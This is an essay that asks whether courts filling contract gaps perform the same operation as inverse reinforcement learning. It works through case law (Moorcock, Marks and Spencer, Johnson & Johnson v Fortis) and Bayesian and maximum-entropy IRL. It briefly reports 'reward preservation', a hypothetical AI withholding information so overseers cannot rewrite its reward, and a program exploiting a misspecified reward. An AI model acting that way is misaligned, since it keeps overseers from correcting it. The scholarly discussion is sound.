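# Is contractual gap-filling by courts the same operation as inverse reinforcement learning?

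## Why might filling a contract gap and learning someone's values look like the same task?

In contractual gap-filling, a court supplies a term when the express terms of a contract do not settle the point in dispute. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which computer scientists have worked on since about 2000, is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what someone wants from what they do. The two fields developed separately, but people in each describe their problem in similar words. Someone must act on another person's wishes with only partial evidence of them, in a situation the evidence does not cover.

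### Gaps and hypothetical bargains

A gap is a point in dispute that the express terms of a contract do not settle. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) gives some well-known examples. In one, two firms tie their price to a published index, and the index disappears. In another, a music hall burns down after somebody has hired it. An English court held in 1863 that both sides' duties had depended all along on the hall's continued existence, although the contract contained no such words.

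Lawyers disagree about which silences in a contract count as gaps. Parties may leave a point out because they know what rule the law will apply and are content with it, which Arbel and Hoffman would call efficient drafting. They also cite the judge and scholar Richard Posner, who observed that one can always redescribe an ambiguous phrase as a gap in what the parties expressed. Charny (1991) pointed out in *Hypothetical Bargains* that a court that refuses to add a term is still applying a background rule, under which the express terms operate alone when the contract is silent.

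Here is a case small enough to work through in full. A mill must deliver flour to a bakery at a fixed price. A bridge on the road between them closes, and the contract is silent about closed roads. The mill's lorry can still get through by a detour, which costs the mill an extra £40. The bakery could send its own van to collect the flour, which would cost the bakery £70. Delivery is worth £100 to the bakery, and the flour is worth the same if the bakery fetches it. Each side thinks the closure is the other's problem, and they end up before a judge. (A strict reader might deny that there is a gap here at all: the mill promised to deliver, and a closed bridge does not change the promise. Most of what follows assumes that the judge sees a gap.)

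The usual approach is to ask what the parties would have agreed to had they dealt with the point when they contracted. Lawyers call the answer the hypothetical bargain. An American court quoted by Charny wrote that a court properly picks the terms "for which the parties probably would have bargained, had they anticipated the problem". Courts use different tests to find those terms, but the arithmetic is simple for the mill and the bakery. The price doesn't affect their combined gain, because it only moves money from one to the other. If the mill takes the detour, they gain £100 − £40 = £60 together. If the bakery collects, they gain £100 − £70 = £30. If the flour never moves, they gain nothing. So if they had thought about the bridge, they would probably have agreed that the mill would drive, and adjusted the price. Suppose both had put the chance of a closure at one in ten, and both cared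 only about average cost. The bakery would have paid up to £7 extra for a clause that spared it the trip, and the mill would have accepted anything above £4.

These figures determine who drives but not who pays, because the total is £60 whether the clause has the mill absorb the £40 or bill the bakery for it.

The calculation also assumed that both parties knew all the numbers, and real parties often do not. Charny shows that the phrase "what the parties would have agreed to" leaves two choices open. The first is how general to be, since the judge can ask about this mill and this bakery, with their particular habits and worries, or about mills and bakeries as a class. The second is how far to idealise the parties, since the judge can imagine them with their actual knowledge and bargaining skill, or as perfectly informed and rational. The two choices are independent, so there are four possible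 questions, each of which can have a different answer. For example, a baker who wrongly believed that the detour cost £90 might have agreed to collect the flour, but a judge who idealises the parties would still give the driving to the mill.

### Reward functions and inverse reinforcement learning

A reward function is a rule that gives each situation and action a number representing how much somebody wants it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the rule, and the machine searches for a way of acting that earns a high total. Suppose the mill's owner hands the lorries over to a program and scores it at 100 points for each delivery, less one point for every pound spent. When the bridge closes, this function works well enough if the only options are the detour, which scores 60, and giving up, which scores 0. But if there is also a short cut across a neighbour's barley that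 costs £5 in fuel, the program takes it, because it scores 95. The owner never wanted the lorries to cross the barley, but the reward function has no penalty for doing so.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL Part II*, contrasts IRL with the forward problem, in which the reward is fixed and known and the learner looks for good behaviour. In IRL, one has records of an expert's behaviour and asks whether the reward the expert was pursuing can be recovered from them. IRL is one kind of value learning, which covers any method by which a machine learns what people want instead of receiving full instructions.

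*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), an early paper on extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, found that a large set of reward functions will typically fit the same behaviour. The field still faces this difficulty. For example, suppose the mill's driver takes the lorry across the bridge every morning for a year. The driver may be saving fuel, or may dislike the hills on the other road. Both explanations predict the same route while the bridge is open, so more mornings of observation can't distinguish them until the bridge closes and they predict different routes.

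A judge with the flour contract is in much the same position. A year of ordinary deliveries is consistent with many understandings about closed roads, and the dispute arises on the first day their differences matter. This resemblance is probably the best reason to suspect the two tasks are related. In both, the evidence doesn't cover the case in question, so an answer requires some view about what produced the evidence.

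The comparison matters because developers now use methods from this family on language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reviews the training of these models from the perspective of IRL. It stresses that developers need to use data about people to build reward models, which are neural networks that score a system's answers.

### Where the comparison comes from

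Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, linked reward functions to contracts in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They proposed that people who worry about machines with the wrong objectives should read the literature on contracts with missing terms. In both fields, a principal, meaning the person whose wishes an agent or a machine ought to serve, has trouble communicating those wishes.

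Economists imagine an ideal agreement called a complete contingent contract, which is enforceable and specifies what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. A correct reward function would likewise give the right value to every combination of state and action. The two are nearly the same object, a very long list of circumstances and actions with a number for each. A complete flour contract would have entries for the open bridge, the closed bridge, the closed bridge in a week when the lorry is in for repair, and so on without end. In practice, nobody writes a contract or a reward function this complete.

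In a shorter version of the paper, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) list the reasons for the shortfall in two matching columns. The first two columns below restate theirs, and the third applies each reason to the flour contract.

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified | How it might have happened at the mill |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded rationality: drafters cannot think of every contingency | Bounded rationality: designers cannot either, and side effects follow | The bridge never crossed anyone's mind |
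| Thinking and drafting cost money | Engineering and design cost money | A clause on closed roads would have cost more in lawyers' fees than it was worth |
| Non-contractibility: nobody can describe the matter or prove it to an enforcer | Non-implementability: nobody knows how to make a machine learn it | The parties wanted "reasonable effort" from the driver and saw no way to prove it |
| Planned renegotiation | Planned revision of the reward | They meant to telephone each other if the road closed |
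| Planned completion by a third party in a dispute | Planned completion by a third party | They were content to leave it to a judge |
| Strategic behaviour | Adversarial blinding; reward preservation | The mill knew that the council was about to repair the bridge, and kept quiet |

The first two rows carry over easily. To illustrate side effects, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use a stock example from AI safety research, in which a robot rewarded only for moving boxes ignores a vase in its path. The designer forgot to account for the vase, just as the mill and the bakery forgot to account for the bridge in their contract.

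The analogy is weaker for non-contractibility. A contract term may fail because a court could not check the facts at reasonable cost, even though both parties know exactly what they want and could recognise it. The counterpart for machines is a learning problem that no known technique solves. A better algorithm might solve that problem, but it would not necessarily help a court verify the facts.

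The two rows about planning cover parties who could have written a fuller contract but had good reason to wait. They expected to know more later, and planned either to renegotiate or to rely on an adjudicator who would have better information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare these cases to a designer who puts off decisions about the reward until more is known. Completion by a third party is the most suggestive entry in the table for gap-filling, because the parties planned for the court's role. They left a term blank on purpose and relied on the court to work out what belonged there.

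In the longer paper, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that strategic behaviour is the reason that carries over less obviously from contracts, where the idea is familiar. A party with private information may avoid raising a subject because doing so would reveal the information and worsen its deal. If a mill that knew about the coming repairs had mentioned them, it would have had to lower its price or accept a clause about detours. It said nothing, kept the price and hoped to win the argument later.

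The mill has no obvious counterpart when a designer writes a reward function. The designer is not bargaining against the machine, and an ordinary program has no private information to withhold at the design stage. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer two substitutes. In adversarial blinding, designers deliberately give a system an incomplete specification of what they care about. They compare this to domain adaptation, where engineers have little data from the setting of interest and must train mostly on data from another. In reward preservation, a machine that predicts that a human may rewrite its reward withholds information to keep its current one. Reward preservation is closer to what the mill did, because one side hides information from the other. But they associated it with systems more advanced than those of 2019, and it concerns an existing reward, whereas the mill's silence shaped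 the contract from the start.

This weak spot matters because a contract has two parties with partly opposed interests, and one of them may have left the gap to gain an advantage over the other. Arbel and Hoffman sort contractual silences into three kinds: the parties failed to think of the contingency, they shared an understanding but judged it too expensive to write down, or they knew they disagreed and signed anyway because settling the point would have cost too much. A court can discover a common wish if the parties shared an understanding, but Arbel and Hoffman think there is none to discover if the parties knew they disagreed. The mill that kept quiet about the repairs does not fit neatly into any of the three, since the bakery never knew there was anything to disagree about.

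The table explains why contracts and reward functions end up incomplete, but it does not compare how people complete them. Gaps with similar causes may still need to be filled in different ways. The paper's main proposal is about filling these gaps. Law and culture supply implied terms for human contracts, and machines would need some way to draw on them. Other researchers have since extended the comparison to language models. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) repeats that a complete contract is out of reach for AI systems, and describes the specific implications for language models as underexplored.

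### A weak thesis and a strong one

The statement that gap-filling and value learning are alike can mean two different things. The weaker claim is that both infer unstated wishes from partial evidence. This is surely true of much gap-filling, but it is also true of many other tasks, such as choosing a birthday present, so it doesn't show that courts and algorithms have much else in common.

The strong form of the claim is that gap-filling and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are the same operation. On this view, the judge in the flour case is solving an IRL problem, whether or not the judge thinks of it that way. The contract and the parties' dealings are the observed behaviour, and the parties' preferences are the hidden reward function. The term the court adds, called an implied term, is the one that scores best under that function once the bridge has closed.

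None of the works discussed so far claims that gap-filling and IRL are the same operation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield present IRL as one response to the difficulty of specifying rewards, and do not equate it with what judges do. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell 2021), a dissertation that collects earlier joint work, treats the principal's goal as uncertain and models the principal and the machine as players in a cooperative game, where the principal may act so as to teach the machine. It argues that this leads to different solutions from those of ordinary IRL.

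The closest statement from the legal side is in Arbel's *Time & Contract Interpretation* (2025), which defines contract interpretation as estimating what parties distant in time meant to say, or would have said, about a specific contingency. Arbel treats this as a prediction task and thinks lawyers can learn from machine learning, the field that builds prediction models. This view is much stronger than the weak form but still stops short of IRL, which requires a claim about the preferences behind the behaviour. One can predict a missing clause from thousands of similar contracts without taking a view on what anybody wanted.

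We can therefore test the strong form against what courts do. If it is right, skill at filling gaps is just skill at estimating preferences, so any person or machine that estimates them better than a judge would also fill gaps better. It would also follow that a court that knowingly gives the mill and the bakery a term they would both have rejected has made a mistake, whatever its reasons.

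## What do courts ask when a contract is silent?

A judge with a silent contract starts from the words the parties did write. The UK Supreme Court, in *Marks and Spencer plc v BNP Paribas Securities Services Trust Company (Jersey)* (2015), held that a judge normally has to settle what the express terms mean before considering any addition, because no added term may contradict them. If the point is still open, the judge considers implying a term in fact, which means a term drawn from this particular contract and from what both parties knew when they made it. (Terms implied in law, which attach to every contract of a kind, rest on different grounds.)

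### Business efficacy and the officious bystander

The oldest English test still in regular use comes from *The Moorcock* (1889). A shipowner had agreed with the owners of a wharf on the Thames to unload a steamship at their jetty. Both sides knew the ship would sit on the riverbed at low tide. When the tide went out, the ship settled on a ridge of hard ground and was damaged. The contract did not mention the riverbed, and the wharf owners did not control it. The Court of Appeal still held them liable, because they had implicitly promised to take reasonable care to find out whether the berth was safe.

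Lord Justice Bowen explained that the law infers such a term from the presumed intention of the parties, so that the deal works as both must have meant it to. Lawyers call this the business efficacy test. The judges added only a promise that the wharf owners would take care over the state of the riverbed, not a guarantee of its condition.

The other famous test comes from *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries* (1939). Southern Foundries had appointed Shirlaw managing director for ten years. Another company then took over the business and changed its internal rules so that it could remove any director. It removed Shirlaw as a director, and because the managing director had to be a director, he lost that job too, with years left on his contract. No clause expressly forbade this. A majority of the Court of Appeal held that the company had implicitly promised not to remove him during the ten years, and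 the House of Lords upheld his damages by three votes to two.

Lord Justice MacKinnon imagined an officious bystander who interrupts the negotiations to suggest a clause on the point the contract leaves open. A court should imply the clause only if the parties would "testily suppress him with a common 'Oh, of course!'" "Common" means that both parties must give the same answer, so the clause fails the test if one of them would have haggled over it.

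Lord Simon gathered these ideas into five conditions in a 1977 appeal from Australia, and the UK Supreme Court still treats them as the core of the law. Suppose, for example, that the mill asks the judge to add a term requiring the bakery to pay the extra £40 whenever the bridge is closed.

| Lord Simon's condition | The mill's proposed term |
|---|---|
| It is reasonable and equitable | Arguably yes: neither side caused the closure, and the bakery would still gain from the delivery |
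| The contract needs it for business efficacy | No: the mill can deliver by the detour and earn £40 less that day |
| It is so obvious that it goes without saying | No: the bakery would answer the bystander that a fixed price is a fixed price |
| The court can express it clearly | Yes |
| It contradicts no express term | Doubtful, since the parties fixed the price of delivered flour |

Lord Neuberger, who gave the main judgment in the 2015 case, doubted that the first condition adds much, because a term that meets the others will nearly always be reasonable. He said the second and third can be alternatives, although he suspected that a term would rarely meet only one of them. He also said that necessity here does not mean absolute necessity, and he liked Lord Sumption's suggestion that the judge should ask whether the contract would lack commercial or practical coherence without the term.

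The mill would almost certainly lose and have to take the detour at its own expense. Joint gains were also highest if the mill drove, but that calculation did not determine who should pay the £40. An English court settles that question by adding nothing to the contract, because the fixed price then applies whether the bridge is open or closed.

### Actual parties and reasonable ones

In *Attorney General of Belize v Belize Telecom* (2009), the Privy Council, a court in London that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, had to fill a gap in a company's articles of association. Under the articles, whoever held both a special share and a block of at least 37.5% of the company's capital could appoint and remove two directors. One investor met both conditions and appointed two directors, but then lost part of its block and fell below the threshold. Nobody then had the power to remove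 the two directors, and the articles did not provide for this situation. The Privy Council held that such directors leave office once no shareholder holds the qualifying block.

Lord Hoffmann, who gave the judgment, thought that in all such cases a court need only ask what the document, read as a whole against its background, would reasonably be understood to mean. Some lawyers thought this relaxed the old tests, so that a court might now imply a term just because it was reasonable. The courts had a chance to correct that reading in 2015.

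The retailer Marks and Spencer leased offices in London and paid the rent quarterly in advance. It used a clause in the lease to leave early, on 24 January 2012. By then it had paid £309,172.25 in basic rent, plus tax, for a quarter that ran until 24 March. It asked for a refund of the last two months' rent, around £200,000, but no clause provided for one.

Lord Neuberger thought the tenant had a strong case. Without a refund, the landlords would keep rent for a period when the tenant could not use the offices. The result also depended arbitrarily on when the tenant paid the separate sum of £919,800 required to leave early. If it had paid before the December rent fell due, it would have owed only part of that quarter's rent.

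All five judges nevertheless refused to imply the refund. The lease was workable without it, though a little odd. Expert solicitors had drafted the lease, which ran to about 70 pages and already covered several payments connected to an early exit. English courts had also held since 1900 that a landlord may keep rent paid in advance even if the lease ends partway through the period. Lord Neuberger said that, given this background, the tenant would need express words in the lease to get a refund, except in a very clear case.

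The UK Supreme Court also said that a judge who asks what the parties would have agreed is, strictly, asking about notional reasonable people in the same position at the time of the contract, rather than the actual parties. Neither side therefore has to prove what anyone actually intended. Charny described two choices in framing a hypothetical bargain, how general to be and how far to idealise the parties. The English test is fairly particular, since the reasonable people are in the position of this landlord and this tenant and know what both of them knew. But it does idealise the parties, so an English court would probably give the baker no benefit from wrongly believing that the detour cost £90, unless the mill had known of that belief too.

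Lord Neuberger added that a court should not imply a term merely because the parties would have agreed to it if somebody had suggested it. He called such agreement a necessary ground but not a sufficient one. A judge could therefore be certain about the hypothetical bargain and still have to leave the contract alone, which is a problem for the view that gap-filling is only preference estimation. Lord Neuberger took one reason for caution from an earlier judgment by Sir Thomas Bingham. A judge sees the dispute after something has gone wrong, and hindsight makes it tempting to write the term that suits the outcome. Bingham also warned that silence may be deliberate, since parties who expect to disagree about an event may prefer to leave it out and hope it never happens.

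Two rulings from 2025 went opposite ways. In one of them, *KSY Juice Blends UK Limited v Citrosuco GMBH*, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales added a term. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *Enforceable contract or a mere "agreement to agree"* describes a three-year supply contract that left the parties to agree the price of some of the goods by a certain date. The lower court had thought that part of the contract unenforceable. The appeal judges held that a reasonable or market price applied if the parties failed to agree. According to the law firm Hill Dickinson's *Court of Appeal implies term as to price* (2025), the judges relied on the parties' earlier agreements and on industry norms. This is about as close as English practice comes to inferring a term from past behaviour.

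The other ruling is *Pleon Limited v Leonis Yachting Limited ("The Maltese Falcon")* (2025), from the High Court of England and Wales. Pleon had sold a very large sailing yacht to Leonis, and the deal let Pleon use it free for 61 days shortly after the handover. Leonis promised that the yacht would be seaworthy and in full working order during that time. A generator failed and cut the trip short. Leonis argued that Pleon had maintained the yacht poorly before the sale, causing the failure, and that Leonis had had less than two weeks to fix the problem.

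Two of the three arbitrators implied a term that Leonis's promise depended on proper maintenance of the yacht before the sale. The third accepted that there was a powerful commercial argument for the term but thought it contradicted the express promise. On appeal, the High Court refused to imply the term. Leonis had had the chance to test the yacht before buying it, had bought it without any promise about its maintenance, and had then promised Pleon a seaworthy vessel. The judge read these terms together as placing the risk on Leonis. Leonis would probably have asked for the exception if anyone had raised the point, but it is much less clear that Pleon would have said "of course".

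English judges still imply terms that limit a contract's apparently broad wording. In 2024, for example, the Supreme Court stopped Tesco from dismissing some of its workers in order to rehire them on lower pay. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *tesco express and implied terms put paid to firing and rehiring*, called the case unusual but said it left the two standard tests, business efficacy and obviousness, unchanged.

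### The American tests

American courts adopted the reasoning of *The Moorcock*. In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), a fashion designer had given Otis Wood the exclusive right to place her endorsement on other people's goods, in return for half of the profits. She then endorsed goods without him and kept the money. When he sued, she argued that there was no binding contract because he had never promised to do anything. Judge Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals quoted Bowen's words about business efficacy and reasoned that Wood, by promising to share the profits and render monthly accounts, had also promised to make reasonable efforts to earn some. Without that promise, Lady Duff-Gordon would have given Wood exclusive rights to her endorsement for at least a year while he was free to do nothing.

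The American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practitioners, later stated a general rule in section 204 of its *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981). When parties have made a contract but have not agreed on a term that is essential to settling their rights and duties, the court supplies a term that is reasonable in the circumstances. The Restatement is not legislation, but courts often follow it.

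Comment d, an official note to the section, describes two stages in finding the reasonable term. First, the judge may consider the meaning of the words the parties used and the hypothetical bargain, meaning the probability that they would have adopted a particular term if someone had raised the question. Where there is in fact no agreement, however, the court should choose a term that fits "community standards of fairness and policy" rather than analyse a hypothetical model of the bargaining process.

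In the mill case, the judge could probably settle who drives at the first stage, because the detour costs £30 less than sending the bakery's van. If the contract left the cost open, the judge could not tell from the figures how the parties would have split the £40, and would move to the second stage and ask what traders in the district regard as fair. The boundary between the stages is blurred. Section 204 applies only when the parties have not agreed, so the second stage could be read as covering every case under the section. On that reading, the probable bargain is little more than one piece of evidence about what is reasonable.

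Delaware courts are stricter, and their approach matters because many large American companies contract under Delaware law. Every Delaware contract contains an implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which the courts use in two ways. The first is to limit a party's discretion. In a 1948 case, for example, an underwriter could cancel a sale if, in its "absolute judgment", market conditions made the sale inadvisable. The court held that the underwriter still had to exercise that judgment sincerely and fairly. The second is to deal with developments that the parties did not foresee.

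That second use was at stake in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Johnson & Johnson and Ethicon, Inc. v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026). Johnson & Johnson bought Auris, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019. It paid $3.4 billion at once and promised up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached certain milestones. Eight of these concerned approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the contract defined each by reference to "510(k) premarket notification", a relatively quick procedure for devices that resemble one already on the market. Six months after the signing, the FDA announced that robots like Auris's main product, iPlatform, could not use the 510(k) procedure for their first approval and would have to use De Novo, a procedure for new kinds of device. The contract had no clause for this event.

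The trial court found that both sides had assumed at signing that the 510(k) procedure would be available. It also found that the change would have delayed iPlatform by only about sixty days, well within a five-month margin Auris had built into the schedule, and would not have materially affected cost. It concluded that Johnson & Johnson should have pursued De Novo approval and treated it as equivalent. This is quite close to what the strong thesis predicts, because the judge worked out that the parties cared about clearance to sell the robot and applied that to a situation they had not planned for.

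The Delaware Supreme Court reversed this part of the ruling in January 2026. It left in place the finding that the change was immaterial, but held that there was no gap to fill. The parties had named one procedure in every regulatory milestone, although De Novo already existed, and they could easily have added "or any alternative". The contract also let Johnson & Johnson consider FDA "developments" when deciding how hard to work towards approval. The FDA had warned Auris in October 2018 that the 510(k) procedure might be unavailable.

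Fortis, which represented Auris's former shareholders, replied that 510(k) had been the only logical choice when the parties signed. The judges answered that this showed how likely the parties thought the change was, but the legal question was whether they could have foreseen it. The covenant covers developments that nobody could have anticipated, not those that the parties "simply failed to consider".

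The trial court had calculated damages by multiplying each missed payment by the parties' own estimate of the chance of success. For the first milestone, that was 75% of $400 million, so the reversal removed $300 million. The former shareholders kept their damages for the later iPlatform milestones because the quicker procedure would have been available again once iPlatform had its first approval, and Johnson & Johnson had breached an express promise to make commercially reasonable efforts.

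One could defend the foreseeability rule as a rough inference about what people want. Experienced negotiators who see a risk and write nothing about it may well have chosen to let whichever party it fell on bear it. But the rule also applies to risks the parties overlooked, where silence isn't evidence of a choice. In those cases the court is holding the parties to a standard of care in drafting.

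Suppose the flour contract had required the mill to deliver "by the bridge road". The bridge closes, and the bakery asks the court to add a term requiring the mill to take the detour. The parties would very probably have agreed to this term, because it raises their joint gain from £30 to £60. But a Delaware judge following the 2026 ruling would probably refuse to add it, because the parties could have foreseen that the bridge might close and written "or by any other road". The bakery would then have to send its own van or offer the mill between £40 and £70 to make the trip.

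### The hypothetical will in German law

German courts refer openly to the hypothetical bargain. Their method is called *ergänzende Vertragsauslegung*, or supplementary interpretation. They base it on section 157 of the Civil Code, which requires judges to interpret contracts according to good faith, with regard to customary practice. The judge must first find a gap that is contrary to the parties' own plan. The judge then asks about the parties' hypothetical will, meaning what they would have agreed if they had thought of the point and had acted as honest people who gave fair weight to both sides' interests.

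A well-known 1954 decision concerned two doctors in different towns who had swapped practices. One of them soon wanted to return and open a surgery near the old one. The contract did not forbid it. The Federal Court of Justice held that fair-minded doctors would have ruled out such a return for two or three years, because the returning doctor would take back the patients the swap was meant to transfer.

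A German judge looking for the parties' "hypothetical will" imagines them as honest people who weigh their interests fairly, whether or not the actual parties would have done so. In the flour case, the judge could conclude that the mill should drive, and could also ask whether honest traders would have shared the £40. An English judge similarly imagines reasonable people, but the German method allows more room to add terms because it has no equivalent of the English rule that it isn't enough to show the parties would probably have agreed to a term.

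### Interpretation or construction?

Lord Hoffmann and Lord Neuberger also disagreed about what kind of activity gap-filling is. Lord Hoffmann held that a court implying a term adds nothing to the document and only spells out what it means. Lord Neuberger objected that a judge cannot interpret words that are not there. He accepted that interpreting express terms and implying new ones both help to determine a contract's content, but regarded them as different processes with different rules. Lord Carnwath, who agreed about the result, thought the distinction had little practical significance. He thought a judge doing either was trying to discover what the parties had agreed or must have intended, and could go back and forth between the two. In *Belize It or Not*, McCunn (2016) called Lord Neuberger's separation of the two retrograde.

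American scholars describe this dispute more precisely by distinguishing interpretation from construction. English judges often use "construction" to mean interpretation. Klass (2018), in *Interpretation and Construction in Contract Law*, defines interpretation as identifying the meaning of words or actions, and construction as determining their legal effect. People also interpret each other outside the law, but rules of construction exist only in law. They have the form "when a person says or does this, the legal result is that".

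There are two views of how interpretation and construction fit together. Francis Lieber, who introduced the distinction in 1839, thought that interpretation was often enough by itself. Construction was needed only when a text contradicted itself, when its authors had not foreseen the case, or when its meaning conflicted with some higher rule. On this view, gap-filling is a separate task that begins when interpretation can't settle the question. Samuel Williston, who wrote a leading American treatise on contracts, held a similar view. Arthur Corbin, a later treatise writer, held that a court always needs a rule of construction, even when the contract is clear.

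Klass (2019), in *Contracts, Constitutions, and Getting the Interpretation-Construction Distinction Right*, agrees with Corbin. Lieber was thinking mainly of statutes and constitutions, where a reader may be trying to find out what a sovereign has commanded. The parties to a contract are not sovereigns. Their agreement binds them because contract law gives it legal effect, which it does not always do. A court will not enforce a promise obtained by fraud, or a promise to work for less than the minimum wage, however plain the words. When a contract is silent, a default rule supplies the answer, and this too is construction. So even on an ordinary morning with the bridge open, a judge who holds that the mill owes the bakery flour has both interpreted the word "deliver" and applied a rule that turns promises of this kind into duties.

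Klass seems right about the law as courts practise it. If Lord Hoffmann's account were complete, a court would fill a gap solely by finding something out, as an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm does. On Klass's account, a legal rule determines what the court does with what it finds. A supporter of the strong thesis can reply that a machine also needs a further step, since a reward function has no effect until a program uses it to choose actions.

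The answer works only in part, because rules of construction also determine what the judge may look for. Klass argues that a text can have several kinds of meaning, such as what the speaker privately intended and what a reasonable listener would have understood, and that a rule of construction selects the one that counts. Lord Neuberger's choice of notional reasonable people over the actual parties is such a rule. Some rules even exclude good evidence. For example, a plain meaning rule makes the judge ignore context that might reveal what the parties had in mind. Klass cites a defence of such rules by Schwartz and Scott, who argue that experienced firms care less about accurate interpretation than about predictable and inexpensive rulings. This defence still rests on what the parties want, but in the sense of what such firms want from courts in general.

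The rules also affect what a contract means, because people who know them write their contracts with them in mind. Klass points out that a reader may therefore need to know the law to tell what the parties meant. In the Marks and Spencer case, for example, the lease's silence about refunds could, taken alone, have been an oversight. It looked more like a choice because solicitors on both sides could be expected to know that, under a rule more than a century old, the landlords would keep the rent.

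## How does inverse reinforcement learning infer what someone wants?

Courts have rules about which evidence of the parties' wishes counts. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) similarly depends on an assumption about how people's actions relate to their wishes. The researcher chooses a formula for how likely a person with given wishes is to act in a given way, then uses it to calculate which wishes are likely given the person's actions.

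### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process, a model of someone making a series of decisions. It has states (the situations she can be in), actions (what she can do in each) and probabilities for where each action will lead. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. At the mill, one state might be "lorry at the bridge, bridge closed", and the actions might be to wait or take the detour.

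An action's reward is what the person gets at once. Its value is that reward plus the rewards that follow if she goes on to choose well, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. A detour has a low reward because it burns fuel, but it can have a high value if it gets the flour delivered on time.

Ng and Russell studied the inverse problem, which is to infer rewards from observed behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes their two reasons for wanting to solve it. They wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give a machine a reward function that would let it act successfully in the same domain.

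Russell's 1998 definition of the problem, which Ramachandran and Amir (2007) quote in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, requires a model of the environment and a record of what the person could perceive, as well as a record of their behaviour. For example, an observer who doesn't know that a bridge was closed may conclude that someone took a hilly detour because they love hills.

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, so in every state the action the person took must be worth at least as much to her as any alternative. Even a reward function that gives zero to everything meets this condition, because then no action is better than any other. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they chose among the candidates by preferring, roughly, a reward function that made the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. This method produces a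 single answer without measuring how certain it is, and it works poorly when people sometimes make mistakes.

### Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir dealt with both problems by giving each candidate reward function a probability. The observer starts with a prior, which is the probability of each candidate before seeing any behaviour. The observer then works out each candidate's likelihood, which is how probable the observed behaviour would be if that candidate were the true one. Finally, the observer multiplies each candidate's prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to one. This gives the posterior, which is the probability of each candidate after seeing the behaviour.

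The likelihood has to allow for imperfect people. The usual assumption is noisy rationality, which means that people choose better options more often, but not always. As a formula:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. Dividing by the total for all the available actions turns these values into probabilities. The number β, which is zero or more, represents how reliably the person picks the better option.

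Suppose the bridge sometimes shuts for an hour, and the mill's manager has to decide whether the lorry waits or takes the detour. An observer doesn't know whether she values punctuality, so he gives each possibility a probability of 0.5 and sets β to 1.

| | Value of the detour | Value of waiting | Chance that she takes the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prizes punctuality | 2 | 0 | e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88 |
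| She does not | 0 | 1 | e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹) = 0.27 |

When she takes the detour, the observer multiplies each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 and 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.135. The probability that she prizes punctuality is now 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.135), or about 0.77. If she takes the detour again, it rises to about 0.91.

If she waits the second time instead, the probability that she is punctual falls to about 0.35, below where it started. Waiting is stronger evidence than not waiting, because a punctual manager would wait only 12% of the time and the other kind would wait 73%.

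The result also depends on β and on the prior. With β = 0, both kinds of manager choose at random, so the probability that she prizes punctuality stays at 0.5 however many detours she takes. With β = 5, a single detour raises it above 0.99, which would badly mislead the observer if she had only misread the clock. If β is 1 but the observer starts out thinking that only one manager in ten prizes punctuality, two detours raise the probability to just 0.54.

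Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for a program acting for the manager is the one that would be optimal for the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. After one detour and one wait, for example, the detour is worth 0.35 × 2 = 0.70 on average and waiting is worth 0.65 × 1 = 0.65. The program should take the detour, even though she probably doesn't prize punctuality, because she loses more if it wrongly waits than if it wrongly takes the detour.

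Real problems have far too many possible reward functions to list. Ramachandran and Amir's program takes a random walk among them, spending more time on the probable ones, and averages those it visits. They tested it on simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using agents that were good but not perfect. The estimates were considerably closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's method. They also showed that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of theirs, because it returns the single most probable reward function when the person always acts optimally and the prior favours rewards close to zero.

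The method assumes that the person is trying to get as much reward as she can and that her policy doesn't change over time, so a manager who took the detour once to see how long it was would mislead the observer. Researchers can relax some of these assumptions. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the framework also works with other models of how people choose, each of which gives a different likelihood. In one extension described in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the learner can ask the expert for demonstrations in the states where the learner is most uncertain.

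### Maximum-entropy IRL

Another widely used version came from a study of taxi drivers. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) treated the reward of a route as a weighted sum of its features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and tried to recover the weights. Abbeel and Ng had earlier proposed finding a policy whose features match the observed ones on average, but many patterns of behaviour can have the same average. If drivers cover five miles of motorway per trip on average, they may all drive five miles, or half may drive ten and the rest none.

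Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy to choose among these patterns. It selects the most spread-out set of probabilities that matches the averages, so that the model includes no preferences beyond those the data require. When the outcome of each action is certain, as on a road map, the probability of a route is proportional to exp(its total reward). To find the weights, a program starts with a guess, works out which routes the guess predicts, and adjusts the weights until the features of the predicted routes match those of the real ones.

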